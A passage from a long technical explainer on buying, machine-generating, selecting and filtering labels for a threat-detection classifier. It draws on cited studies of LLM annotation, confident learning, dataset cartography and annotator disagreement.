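Some of the money could go on a larger model, which may need fewer labels. Mallen and Belrose repeated their experiment on exam questions with models of different sizes. Training on 256 or 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but it brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the fewest that the company's fine-tuning service accepted.

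*How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for texts in African languages. A simple model that sorts news by topic needs 400 to 800 labels per language to reach 90% to 95% of its best possible performance. Earlier work with a large language model reached about 93% of full performance with ten examples per topic. The choice is therefore between about 40 labels with a graphics processor and 400 labels with a laptop. For sentiment on social media, where people express the same opinion in many more ways, the paper recommends thousands of labels and a pre-trained model.

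A larger model adds to the cost of every message it classifies, while labels are a one-time expense. For a service that carries a million messages a day, buying several thousand more labels may be cheaper than running a model ten times the size.

In the same work on African languages, classifiers trained on 25 to 100 labels in a new language, plus labelled news from other African languages, were about as accurate as classifiers trained on several times as many labels in the new language alone. Once the new language had more than a few hundred labels, adding the data from other languages lowered accuracy. Adding more varied data can therefore help a small training set but harm a larger one, if the added data differs from the data the classifier will be used on.

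### Language models as cheap annotators

Human labels now cost more than ten times as much as labels from a model. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowdworkers about 8.3 cents per label to mark hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent each.

They trained four small classifiers on each set of labels and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. One classifier scored 0.726 with 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. It scored 0.760 with the same number of GPT-5.2 labels, which cost about $4, and 0.771 with 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $28. Two of the other classifiers also scored higher with the large GPT-5.2 set than with the human labels, but the fourth scored higher with the human labels, at 0.740 against 0.718.

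Each human training label came from one crowdworker rather than an expert, and crowdworkers agreed only moderately on this task. The test labels came from the votes of three or six people, so they were probably more accurate. The experiment is best read as a comparison of two cheap sources of labels, and it doesn't show that a language model can replace a careful expert.

The wording of the question also mattered. Hakimi and colleagues asked people and models whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration and, separately, whether it portrayed them negatively. When they asked GPT-5.2 for a single overall judgement instead, classifiers trained on 3,800 of its labels scored 0.018 to 0.050 lower. A better question costs almost nothing per label, so it is worth trying before buying more labels or better annotators.

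In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), classifiers trained on 1,497 human-labelled tweets scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher in F1 than classifiers trained on the same number of machine-labelled tweets. Using 7.6 times as many machine labels reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points, and the machine labelling cost less than $0.70 in total. At that price, the service could use both kinds of label and still spend nearly all its money on the human ones.

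Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, tested that combination on hate speech. They took a classifier trained on one public dataset and adapted it to another, in six pairings of three datasets. They had Llama-3 8B label posts from the new dataset and kept the labels it gave a probability of at least 85%. They then added human labels for randomly chosen posts. The table gives the average AUC, the probability that a random hateful post scores higher than a random harmless one.

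| Human labels bought | Human labels only | Human and Llama-3 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.672 | 0.861 |
| 200 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.882 |
| 2,000 | 0.891 | 0.899 |

The machine labels raised the score by 0.100 with 200 human labels, but by only 0.008 with 2,000. This fits the regimes that Mallen and Belrose described, even though about 22% of the machine labels were wrong. With a weaker labelling model, whose confident labels were wrong 41% of the time, the gain was 0.032 with 200 human labels, and there was no gain with 2,000.

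A change in the test data undid much of the gain. One of the datasets, HatEval, has an official test set in which tweets with certain hashtags and words are hateful at a different rate than in the training data. Llama-3 scored 0.763 there, while the classifiers trained on its labels and 2,000 human ones scored 0.657 and 0.683. Shubeli and colleagues had taken those human labels from the official training data, so the labels may have reinforced patterns that did not hold in the test set. A few hundred labels from the new source would probably have helped more than additional labels from the old one, though the researchers did not test this directly.

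Classifiers trained on machine labels can also be more confident in their mistakes. Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their mistakes with more than 90% confidence, compared with 11% to 30% for classifiers trained on the large set of GPT-5.2 labels. A moderation team that reviews only low-confidence messages would therefore miss more of the latter's errors. Every labelling model Hakimi and colleagues tried also marked far more comments about border control as hostile than people did, and buying more labels from the same model would repeat this systematic error.

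### Choosing which messages to label

The best-known alternative to choosing messages at random is uncertainty sampling, in which the service trains a classifier on the labels it has so far and buys new ones for the messages whose predicted class is least certain. With two classes, these are the messages with scores closest to 0.5. The idea is that a label for a message scoring 0.99 would probably change nothing, while a label for one scoring 0.5 must shift the classifier toward one class or the other.

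Mallen and Belrose used it to choose their good labels after the weak stage of training. At a budget of $257, it raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. At every other budget it made no difference, because the best plan included either no good labels or so many that the choice mattered little. The method also takes longer, since the experts can't start until the first stage of training has finished.

Uncertainty sampling selects messages near a classifier's boundary, which are often borderline under the written definition too, so annotators make more mistakes on them. If annotators are 90% accurate on clear messages and 60% accurate on borderline ones, then by the same formula as before, a borderline message would have to be 16 times as informative to be worth the same price. Mallen and Belrose's experiment could not show this weakness because it took its good labels from the benchmarks' own answers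 and treated them as correct. Their two-point gain is therefore probably more than a service with ordinary annotators would get. The remedy is to send uncertain messages to experts and clear ones to cheaper labellers.

Recent tests on hate speech also found little benefit on average. Hakimi and colleagues compared four ways of choosing up to 530 comments, two based on uncertainty and two on variety, and none reliably beat random choice. But a language model had already removed comments unrelated to immigration, and GPT-5.2 classified more than a fifth of the rest as hostile. Random choice should do much worse on the messaging service's raw traffic, where fewer than one message in a hundred may be a threat.

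Shubeli and colleagues compared five rules for choosing which posts humans should label and found that average AUC differed by less than 0.01 between them. When the new dataset was HateXplain, however, the classifier overtook Llama-3 after 800 human labels if the posts chosen were those Llama-3 was least sure of, compared with 1,200 or 1,600 if they were chosen at random. Another rule chose the posts on which Llama-3 and the classifier disagreed most. Llama-3 had mislabelled about 40% of these, compared with 26% of random posts, so disagreement is useful for finding labelling errors even when the final score barely changes.

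Sheng and colleagues found that choosing which examples to relabel by how mixed their votes are works badly in the long run. A 600-to-400 vote is very mixed, but its majority is almost certainly right, while three matching votes may all be wrong. Their better measure is the probability that further votes would eventually overturn the majority, given no prior knowledge of the annotators' accuracy. This is 31% after a two-to-one vote and 6% after three matching votes. They multiplied this probability by the model's own uncertainty and took the square root.

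With annotators who were 60% accurate, using this combined score to assign extra labels gave an average accuracy of 79.5% across the 12 datasets, compared with 73.7% for spreading them evenly. Using only the model's uncertainty gave 78.8%, and using only the votes gave 76.4%.

If the first three annotators vote two to one that the overcoat threat is harmless and the classifier gives it 0.35, the combined score is 0.33, close to the maximum of 0.5, and the service checks the message again. If all three call it harmless and the classifier gives it 0.05, the combined score is 0.06 and the service spends its money on other messages. Every method based on uncertainty can miss threats that are confidently judged harmless, so the service still has to search deliberately for unfamiliar kinds of threat.

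### Training on easier examples

Experts charge most for difficult cases, so it would save money if a classifier could learn from easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on exam questions, mathematics problems and general knowledge. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data could provide:

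share recovered = (*E* − *N*) / (*H* − *N*)

*E* is the accuracy on hard test questions of a model trained on easy questions, *H* that of a model trained on hard questions, and *N* that of a model given no examples. If *N* is 50%, *H* is 60% and *E* is 58%, training on easy questions gives 80% of the benefit of training on hard ones.

With a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, the share was usually between 70% and 100%. The measures of difficulty included school grade, the number of reasoning steps and experts' ratings. For example, a model trained on high-school science questions did about as well on college questions as one trained on college questions.

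Hase and colleagues found that easy data could be the better choice when hard data cost more or was labeled less accurately. When hard examples cost twice as much, spending the same money on easy ones gave better results on hard questions more often than not. When hard examples were mislabeled twice as often, easy ones gave better results once the error rates reached 10% for easy examples and 20% for hard ones.

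The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade training questions recovered 74% of the benefit and third-grade questions 57%. Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question. That may hold for the overcoat threat, if the slang appeared in the model's pre-training data. It is less likely to hold for a rule that the service made up, such as one that treats threats about sport as harmless. The model can't have learned that rule in advance, and plain threats won't teach it which threats the rule treats as harmless.

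Later work is less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the examples in six datasets by how thousands of language models had performed on them, without using human opinions of difficulty. They found that neither easy nor hard training data gave consistent improvements across the whole range, and they recommend training on a range of difficulties. Difficulty for models is more relevant to a classifier than difficulty for humans, since a model can misclassify a message that is obvious to a moderator.

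The two results support different purchases for the messaging service. Easy examples are a good first purchase when hard ones are expensive and often mislabelled, and a strong pre-trained model may handle many harder messages without further help. But easy examples may not always be enough, since Kordi and colleagues' results give good reason to think that filtering out hard ones does more than a little damage. Once the service has enough plain threats and ordinary jokes, the next expert label is probably better spent on a message the classifier gets wrong.

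## Filtering by confidence and checking what was removed

Deleting doubtful examples costs less than buying better labels for them, because the messaging service has already paid for the votes or model scores that the filter uses. Suppose the service has 10,000 messages with three independent labels each. Annotators are right 95% of the time on the 9,000 clear messages and 60% on the 1,000 boundary cases. The service can take the majority label for every message or keep only the messages on which all three annotators agree.

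If one annotator is right with probability *r*, all three are right with probability *r*³ and all three are wrong with probability (1 − *r*)³. That gives these results:

| | Majority label, all messages | Unanimous messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Clear messages | 9,000 | 7,718 |
| Boundary cases | 1,000 | 280 |
| Wrong labels on clear messages | 65 | 1 |
| Wrong labels on boundary cases | 352 | 64 |
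| Label accuracy | 95.8% | 99.2% |

The filter raises label accuracy by more than three percentage points, but it removes 72% of the boundary cases, and 23% of those that remain still have the wrong label. It removes about 2,000 messages in all, and the majority label was correct for about 1,650 of them.

The filter does even worse on threats that most annotators misread. If four in ten annotators recognise the overcoat threat, as assumed earlier, a majority vote labels 35% of such messages correctly, but only 23% of the unanimous labels are correct. Out of 1,000 such threats, the filter would keep 64 labelled as threats and 216 labelled as harmless, so it lowers both label accuracy and coverage on this kind of input.

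### Gaps and overconfident scores

Confidence filters damage a training set in different ways, depending on whether they take the label into account.

Some filters use only the input. For example, the service could drop every message that a labelling model scores between 0.3 and 0.7. This removes "threat" and "harmless" labels alike, so the proportion of each label does not change within any kind of message that remains. However, it leaves a gap in the training data, and any boundary between 0.3 and 0.7 fits the remaining messages equally well. How the classifier labels a message in that gap, such as "Someone should teach that referee a lesson", will depend on its pre-training and on chance.

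Other filters compare each label with a prediction. Suppose readers interpret a certain kind of message differently, so that it is labelled "threat" 70% of the time and "harmless" 30% of the time, and the labelling model correctly gives it a threat score of 0.7. A rule that drops every label with a predicted probability below 0.4 will delete all the "harmless" labels on these messages and keep all the "threat" labels. A classifier retrained on the filtered data will then learn a score close to 1 for these messages, which is overconfident even though the first model's scores were accurate.

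Unanimity has a milder version of the same effect. Among messages that annotators call threats with probability *r*, the share of unanimous labels that say "threat" is

*r*³ / [*r*³ + (1 − *r*)³]

which turns 0.7 into 0.93. The filter also drops 63% of these messages, so it thins the data near the boundary and pushes the remaining labels towards certainty.

### Confident learning

Confident learning is a widely used filter that compares labels with predictions. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, combined several earlier ideas into one procedure and released it as a software package called cleanlab. For the messaging service, it would work like this:

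1. Split the training set into several parts, say four. Train a model on three parts, have it score the fourth, and repeat until every message has a score from a model that did not train on it. Without this step, a model could memorise a wrong label and then appear to confirm it.
2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the models give to that class among messages with that label.
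3. Count each message as confidently belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches both thresholds, use the more probable class. If it reaches neither, leave it out of the count.
4. Scale the counts up to the full dataset, which gives an estimated table of given labels against true ones.
5. Delete the messages that the table identifies as probable errors and retrain.

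Suppose 1,000 messages have the label "threat" and 9,000 have the label "harmless", and the counts in step 3 come out as follows:

| Given label | Confidently a threat | Confidently harmless |
|---|---|---|
| "Threat" | 600 | 60 |
| "Harmless" | 45 | 5,400 |

The first row accounts for 660 of the 1,000 messages labelled "threat". Scaling it up gives an estimated 91 harmless messages labelled "threat". The same calculation for the second row gives an estimated 74 threats labelled "harmless".

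Separate thresholds give a rare class some protection. Predictions tend to be less confident for threats than for harmless messages, so the thresholds might be 0.70 for threats and 0.95 for harmless messages. A correctly labelled overcoat message with a score of 0.35 has a 0.65 probability of being harmless. A filter that removed every message whose label differed from the more probable class would delete it, but confident learning keeps it because 0.65 is below 0.95. If its score were 0.04, confident learning would delete it too.

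Unusual messages are likely to score that low because the first step holds each message out of the training data for the model that scores it. When an overcoat message is the only one of its kind, that model has never trained on anything similar, and Feldman's theory predicts that it will give a wrong answer. Holding messages out exposes label errors that the model would otherwise have memorised, but it also makes correctly labelled rare messages look like errors.

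The method's central assumption, that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class, makes this worse. Northcutt and colleagues consider it reasonable for many datasets, since a leopard is more likely to get the label "jaguar" than "bathtub". For the messaging service, it would mean that annotators miss coded threats no more often than plain ones. The procedure also gives extra weight to the remaining examples of a class that has lost many. In the example above, each remaining threat would get a weight of about 1.08. That restores the balance between threats and harmless messages, but if the deleted threats were mostly coded ones, the extra weight goes mostly to plain ones.

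*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the label errors that confident learning found in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with those that people recognised. The two did not match well, which is another reason to be cautious about filtering by confidence.

### Where filters work well

Filters work much better on errors that researchers have added at random. Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov (2025), in *LARP*, randomly changed 30% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in a table of census records, then removed the 25% of examples with the highest loss. This caught more than 75% of the wrong labels, so at least nine in ten of the removed examples were mislabeled. On CIFAR-10, image classifiers scored between 52% and 62.5% without filtering and about 67% with a filter tuned to each classifier.

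In *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026) tested confident learning and two other filters on satellite and aerial photographs. They added wrong labels, either uniformly or at rates that varied by class, and averaged the gain in accuracy over the three filters.

| Wrong labels added | Average gain from filtering, in percentage points |
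|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 |
| 30% | 11.2 |
| 50% | 15.5 |
| 70% | 4.1 |

When 70% of the labels were wrong, some filters overestimated the noise and left less than a tenth of the training set, so the models overfitted. Confident learning found the smallest share of the wrong labels in 23 of 24 settings, but it was often the best at estimating how many there were. The service could therefore use confident learning to estimate an error rate even if it deleted nothing.

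These conditions are favourable for filtering. Both image collections have balanced classes that are easy to tell apart, and their original labels are almost all correct. The added errors did not depend on the image, so the wrong labels were usually on typical examples, where they stood out. Kröber and colleagues note that input-dependent noise, which is closer to the errors human annotators make, still needs to be tested.

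### Dataset cartography

A single prediction cannot show whether a model is undecided about an example or consistently disagrees with its label. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, separated these cases by recording the model's predictions throughout training. If *pₑ* is the probability that the model gives to an example's label after pass *e* through the data, and there are *E* passes, then:

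confidence = (1/*E*) Σ *pₑ*

variability = √[(1/*E*) Σ (*pₑ* − confidence)²]

Confidence is the average of these probabilities and variability is their standard deviation. Plotting one against the other gives a map with three regions. Here are some imagined results for four messages, all with the label "threat":

| Message | Probability of "threat" after each of five passes | Confidence | Variability | Region |
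|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plain threat | 0.90, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| "I'll kill you if you testify" | 0.30, 0.70, 0.45, 0.85, 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.19 | Ambiguous |
| The joke about the ending, mislabelled | 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Hard to learn |
| The overcoat message | 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.04 | Hard to learn |

"Ambiguous" here describes the model's behaviour. The threat about testifying is clear to any reader, but the model's predictions for it vary because the sentence resembles a joke. The map separates this useful boundary case from the mislabelled joke, which a filter based on confidence alone might not do. It doesn't separate the mislabelled joke from the overcoat message. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that hard-to-learn examples were often labelling errors, but a correctly labelled rare case can also be hard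 to learn.

They tested the value of each region by training a language model on one third of a dataset at a time. The main dataset was WinoGrande, whose questions ask which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. They measured accuracy on held-out WinoGrande questions and on a separately written test of the same skill.

| Training data | WinoGrande | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7% | 86.0% |
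| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Most confident third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the third of examples with the highest confidence gave worse results on both tests than training on a random third. Training on the most ambiguous third nearly matched the full dataset on familiar questions and beat it on the separate test. All the thirds were the same size, so quantity can't explain the differences between them.

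Careful checking of WinoGrande's labels probably helped the hard-to-learn third. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with more hard-to-learn examples, the ambiguous third had a clearer lead. Training on that third gave a score of 63.5% on a separate test, compared with 62.0% for the hard-to-learn third, 61.8% for the full dataset and 60.4% for a random third.

However, training on only the most ambiguous examples failed when they made up less than about a quarter of WinoGrande. The model did no better than always giving the same answer. Replacing some of the ambiguous examples with easy ones fixed this but somewhat lowered accuracy on the separate test.

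### Hard examples when data are plentiful, easy ones when scarce

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) develops a theory of this trade-off. When data are plentiful, developers should keep the hard examples and discard easy ones, which mostly repeat each other. When data are scarce, they should keep the easy ones, because the model has yet to learn the general pattern and a few exceptions would mislead it.

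Error normally falls as a power of the size of the training set, so each further improvement takes many more examples than the last. The theory predicts that error would fall faster with a good enough ranking of examples by difficulty, and Sorscher and colleagues observed this on three image datasets. But *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that rank examples by a score are generally unsuitable once 30% or less of the data remains. This is consistent with the failure on WinoGrande when about a quarter of the data remained.

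The messaging service has many harmless posts and few threats. If it had 29,757 harmless posts and 243 threats, as in the dataset that Chen and colleagues labelled, it could discard thousands of routine greetings and lose little. It should keep every correctly labelled threat, easy or hard, because it has so few. A single confidence cut-off for the whole dataset tends to keep the greetings and discard the threats, because the greetings score high and the threats score low.

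The theory also assumes that the labels are correct. If they aren't, keeping the hardest examples also keeps the mislabeled ones, so the service needs a way to tell the two apart.

### Building hardness and noise separately

Forouzesh and Thiran tested whether any measure can do this. In most datasets nobody knows which examples are hard and which have wrong labels, so they added both difficulty and wrong labels themselves to a collection of photographs in 200 classes. They made some classes harder by giving them fewer images, making their images more varied, or altering images to bring them closer to the boundary with another class. Independently, they replaced up to 40% of the labels in some classes with random ones.

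As expected, neither loss nor confidence could separate hardness from noise. The distance between the model's internal representation of an image and the centre of its labelled class could separate them, at least on average. This distance, measured when the model classified about half of its training images correctly, grew with noise but not with hardness. Forouzesh and Thiran explain that hard images of a class come to resemble each other as training proceeds, while a mislabelled image remains unlike the others in its labelled class.

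They combined this distance with the share of passes on which the model predicted the given label, and compared the combination with existing filters. These are the results when hard classes had a sixteenth as many images as the easiest ones:

| Filter | Data kept | Labels correct | Hard examples kept | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss, cut at the median | 50% | 88% | 3% | 25.8% |
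| Share of passes predicted correctly, cut at the median | 51% | 95% | 0.3% | 25.3% |
| Total loss over training | 83% | 88% | 12% | 30.3% |
| Distance to class centre and share of passes | 83% | 83% | 61% | 34.9% |

The last two rows are the most comparable because both filters kept almost the same amount of data. The filter based on total loss produced cleaner labels but removed 88% of the hard examples, and the classifier trained on the remaining data was 4.6 points less accurate. The filter with the cleanest labels gave the worst classifier in the table, though it also left less data to train on. Even the best filter kept only 61% of the hard examples, while deleting the same number of examples at random would have kept about 83%.

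The results depended heavily on the type of hardness. When the hard images were close to the boundary, the filter based on total loss kept 70% of them, removed 97% of the wrong labels and gave slightly better accuracy than the distance method (50.7% compared with 49.8%). With more varied images, the two performed almost equally. The distance method was clearly better only on rare classes, which suggests that ordinary confidence filters are riskier for rare cases than for boundary cases.

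The overcoat message is a harder test than any of these. The rare images belonged to small classes of their own, so each had a class centre based on similar images. An overcoat message is a rare member of a large class, and it may lie far from the centre of "threat" because plainly worded messages determine that centre. The service could instead measure the distance to the nearest group of similar threats, but it would first need enough of them to form a group.

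On one dataset of photographs with real human labelling errors, the distance method scored 89.9%, compared with 86.2% for total loss. On another, there was almost no difference, with scores of 83.1% and 82.8% respectively.

### Filtering compared with random removal

Filtering shrinks the training set, so a drop in performance may come from having fewer examples rather than from which ones were removed. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, separated the two effects by also deleting the same number of examples at random. They applied confident learning and a filter based on dataset cartography to three collections of Russian text: forum messages labeled by emotion, sentences labeled as linguistically acceptable or unacceptable (RuCoLA), and pairs of statements labeled by whether one follows from the other (TERRa).

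The table shows how macro-F1 changed compared with training on everything.

| Dataset (training examples) | Filter | Removed | Change after filtering | Change after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions (49,123) | Confident learning | 3.7% | −0.003 | −0.003 |
| Emotions | Cartography | 9.3% | −0.009 | −0.012 |
| RuCoLA (8,524) | Confident learning | 18.4% | −0.037 | −0.054 |
| RuCoLA | Cartography | 14.5% | −0.020 | −0.034 |
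| TERRa (2,337) | Confident learning | 35.5% | +0.013 | −0.121 |
| TERRa | Cartography | 11.0% | 0.000 | −0.059 |

Filtering beat random removal in five of the six comparisons and trailed by only 0.0005 in the other. But it beat keeping all the data only once, on the smallest and apparently noisiest dataset. The comparison with random removal shows that the deleted examples were less useful than average, but not necessarily harmful. On RuCoLA, the classifier performed better when they were kept.

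On RuCoLA, both filters removed mostly sentences labeled "unacceptable", the rarer class. These made up 1,289 of the 1,567 sentences that confident learning removed and 1,160 of the 1,234 that the cartography filter removed. The equivalent in a threat classifier would be a filter that removes mostly threats from the training data. The labels on unacceptable sentences may well have been less reliable, but a model also tends to have lower confidence on a rare class, and Shevchenko and Bruches did not have experts check which explanation was right.

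Their cartography filter also differed from the original idea because it removed every example with a confidence below an automatic cut-off, regardless of variability. On the emotions dataset the cut-off was 0.94, so the filter removed an example even if the model had given its label an average probability of 93%. It removed 4,558 examples from that dataset, though only 633 counted as hard to learn.

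Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be chance. The gain of 0.013 on TERRa is especially uncertain because the test set has only about 290 items, so the gain corresponds to roughly four more correct answers. The large losses from random removal on the same dataset are stronger evidence that the filter's deletions were sensible, although a fall of 0.059 after removing a random 11% suggests that results on such a small dataset vary a good deal between runs.

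### Losing whole classes and the ability to doubt

To transmit a task by sending only labels, Shoshani, Gabay and Hoshen (2026), in *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB*, had a model label 14.2 million general photographs with the new task's classes. They then trained a second model on the 1% that the first had labeled with the highest confidence. When the task was to classify aerial scenes into 45 types, this strict filter kept mainly a few easy classes and nearly eliminated some others.

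Reserving part of the budget for each class, with slightly larger shares for the smaller ones, raised accuracy on the aerial scenes from 58.2% to 75.7% without adding any data. The same rule lowered accuracy on identifying aircraft models from 53.6% to 44.6%, probably because it added photographs with worse labels. Strict filtering was still far better than none on the aerial scenes, where training on all the labels gave 31.0%. However, most of the general photographs were irrelevant to the task, whereas the messaging service's examples all come from its own traffic.

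Confidence was also misleading when the photographs were very unlike the task. For classifying blood cells, training on the 1% of photographs with the highest confidence gave 18.2% accuracy, while training on the 1% with the lowest gave 59.3%. A labelling model's confidence is least useful on unfamiliar inputs, which developers add to increase diversity.

The messaging service would need quotas for the kinds of message in its coverage plan, such as slang or voice transcripts. If it set quotas only for its two classes, it could fill the whole "threat" quota with plainly worded messages.

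A strict filter can also remove the examples that teach a model to express doubt. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli trained a small language model to state its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. The training targets came from asking it each question ten times and counting the correct answers. The original plan kept only questions for which the model's most common answer was correct. This filter excluded 893 of 2,000 questions and left almost only high-confidence targets.

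Cacioli measured the probability that a correct answer received a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. It fell from 0.554 before training to 0.509 after training on the filtered questions. Training on all 2,000 questions raised it to 0.774. The second result was not part of the original plan, comes from one model, and needs repeating. The stated confidence was nearly always either 5% or 95%. Still, a classifier trained only on certain examples has none from which to learn when to be uncertain, and this would apply to a threat classifier that sends uncertain messages to human reviewers.

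Some developers filter by influence instead of confidence. Influence is an estimate of whether training on an example helps or hurts performance on a trusted validation set. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *SAFELENS*, used it to filter training data for a guard model that classifies videos. For each training video, they calculated the direction in which it would change the model's weights and compared that with the directions for the validation videos. They kept a video if, on average, it helped with validation videos of its own class and did not hurt across the whole set. This left about 48,000 videos, roughly 40% of those publicly available.

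Nahin and colleagues report that the same model did better when trained on the filtered videos than on the originals. Filtering by influence has an advantage over filtering by confidence, because an example can be hard for the model and still help it. But like the similarity filter that Ilin and colleagues used, an influence filter can discard kinds of input that the validation set lacks.

### A checklist for confidence filters

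Before it deletes anything, the messaging service should run the following checks:

1. **Count removals by class and by kind of message.** An overall figure can hide a great deal. A filter that removes 5% of 30,000 posts deletes 1,500, which could include half of the 243 threats. The service should compare the removal rate for threats with the rate for harmless messages, then break each down by the kinds in its coverage plan. If the filter removes 4% of plain threats and 60% of those in slang, it should send the slang to an expert before deleting any of it.

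2. **Have experts relabel a sample of what the filter removed.** The rules for auditing labels apply here too, and the experts should also check some of the messages that the filter kept. In the unanimity example, a sample of 200 removed messages would contain about 35 wrong labels and 165 correct ones, which is a poor return. The service should restore the messages whose labels prove correct.

3. **Train on everything, on the filtered set and on a randomly reduced set of the same size.** Each version needs several runs with different seeds. If the filtered set beats the random one but loses to the full one, as on RuCoLA, the filter has found weaker examples that are still worth having, and the service should keep them or correct their labels. A second random control should remove the same number from each class as the filter did. If the filtered set does no better than that, the filter's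 choice of examples within each class has added nothing.

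## Handling the examples annotators disagree on

A filter that kept only unanimous labels would delete all 676 posts that Chen, Beland and colleagues' annotators disagreed on. The messaging service has other ways to handle a disputed message, and the right one depends on why people disagreed.

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) traces disagreement over toxic comments to differences between annotators, problems with the text, unclear instructions and chance. The messaging service would meet all four. An annotator who knows that a wooden overcoat is a coffin will disagree with two who don't. Nobody can judge "You know what happens now" without the messages before it. If the definition doesn't mention sport, annotators will split over "Someone should teach that referee a lesson". A tired annotator sometimes presses the wrong key.

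Zhang and colleagues call disagreement reducible if it shrinks when annotators get more context, expertise or time. The rest reflects differences of opinion. Each way of handling a disputed message is based on an assumption about which kind of disagreement it involves.

| Choice | Assumption about the disagreement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the message | The label is unreliable and the message teaches little | Loses boundary cases and rare cases |
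| Take the majority label | The minority made mistakes | Makes a common mistake permanent, as with the overcoat threat |
| Relabel under a sharper definition | The instructions left the case open | Cannot supply missing context |
| Keep a soft label | The split reflects real doubt or differing opinions | Treats ignorance as doubt |
| Create a third class | Doubtful messages form a group worth recognising | Someone still has to decide what to do with them |
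| Oversample the message | The label is right and the message shows where the boundary lies | Repeats any wrong label |
| Refer such messages to a person in use | A reviewer will know more than the classifier | Takes staff time and misses confident mistakes |

A small test can show which assumption holds. The service could give two experts 100 disputed messages along with the surrounding conversations. If the experts agree on a label, the annotators probably lacked knowledge or context, and the service now has a reliable label. If they interpret the rule differently, the definition needs to be clearer. If both say that either label could be right, the message itself is ambiguous.

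### Training on tweets sorted by agreement

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) tested how much a classifier learns from disputed examples. They collected English tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter, and had five crowdworkers mark each one as offensive or not. To limit careless work, they included tweets on which three linguists had agreed, and discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than 70% of those right.

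The final collection had 10,753 tweets, and the workers split three to two on 28% of them. That share is high because Leonardelli and colleagues deliberately included many tweets on which a set of classifiers disagreed. They estimate that it would be about 12% in the tweets they originally gathered. Many of the disputed tweets lacked context, expressed anger at nobody in particular or asked rhetorical questions. The researchers concluded that most of the disagreement came from different readings of the text rather than poor work.

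They then built training sets of 900 tweets for each level of agreement, with equal numbers from each topic and equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive tweets. They fine-tuned BERT on these sets, alone and combined, using the majority label for each tweet. They also replaced the disputed labels with random ones to check whether the original labels contained any information.

| Training tweets | Number | F1 |
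|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 0.746 |
| Four to one | 900 | 0.734 |
| Three to two | 900 | 0.639 |
| Three to two, with random labels | 900 | 0.505 |
| Unanimous and four to one | 1,800 | 0.755 |
| All three levels | 2,700 | 0.745 |
| All three levels, with random labels for three to two | 2,700 | 0.719 |

With random labels, the classifier did about as well as guessing. The majority labels on disputed tweets therefore carry information, and settling such cases by coin toss, as some earlier researchers suggested, discards it. But the classifier learned much less from 900 disputed tweets than from 900 unanimous ones.

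Sheng and colleagues' measure of how likely further votes are to overturn a majority helps to explain the gap. It gives 34% after a three-to-two vote, 11% after a four-to-one vote and 2% after a unanimous vote of five. If those were rates of random error, then by the formula (1 − 2*e*)², 900 disputed tweets would be worth about 88 correctly labelled ones, 900 four-to-one tweets about 550, and 900 unanimous tweets about 845. This rough calculation assumes every tweet has one right label, but it ranks the three groups correctly and predicts that the disputed group will be far behind.

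Adding the disputed tweets to the other 1,800 lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.745, although by the same arithmetic it should have helped slightly. A difference that small could be chance, but adding disputed tweets lowered F1 in all twelve comparisons of this kind in Leonardelli and colleagues' results, by an average of 0.014. Some of these comparisons tested the classifier on a topic missing from its training data, and some started from a classifier already fine-tuned on a general collection of abusive tweets. They share much of their data, so they are not independent. One likely reason for the drop is that, with majority labels, a tweet decided by one vote influences the model as much as a tweet with a unanimous label.

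Earlier work also favoured dropping disputed items. Jamison and Gurevych (2015) filtered out items with low agreement in *Noise or additional information?*, and Leonardelli and colleagues report that this improved classifiers on four of five language tasks.

Disputed tweets did help when there was no other data on the topics. The classifier trained only on the general collection scored 0.667. Fine-tuning it further on 900 disputed tweets raised the score to 0.683, while using 900 unanimous tweets instead raised it to 0.757. A service with no better data for a new kind of message should probably use its disputed examples until it can afford more reliable labels.

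### Which training data help with disputed messages

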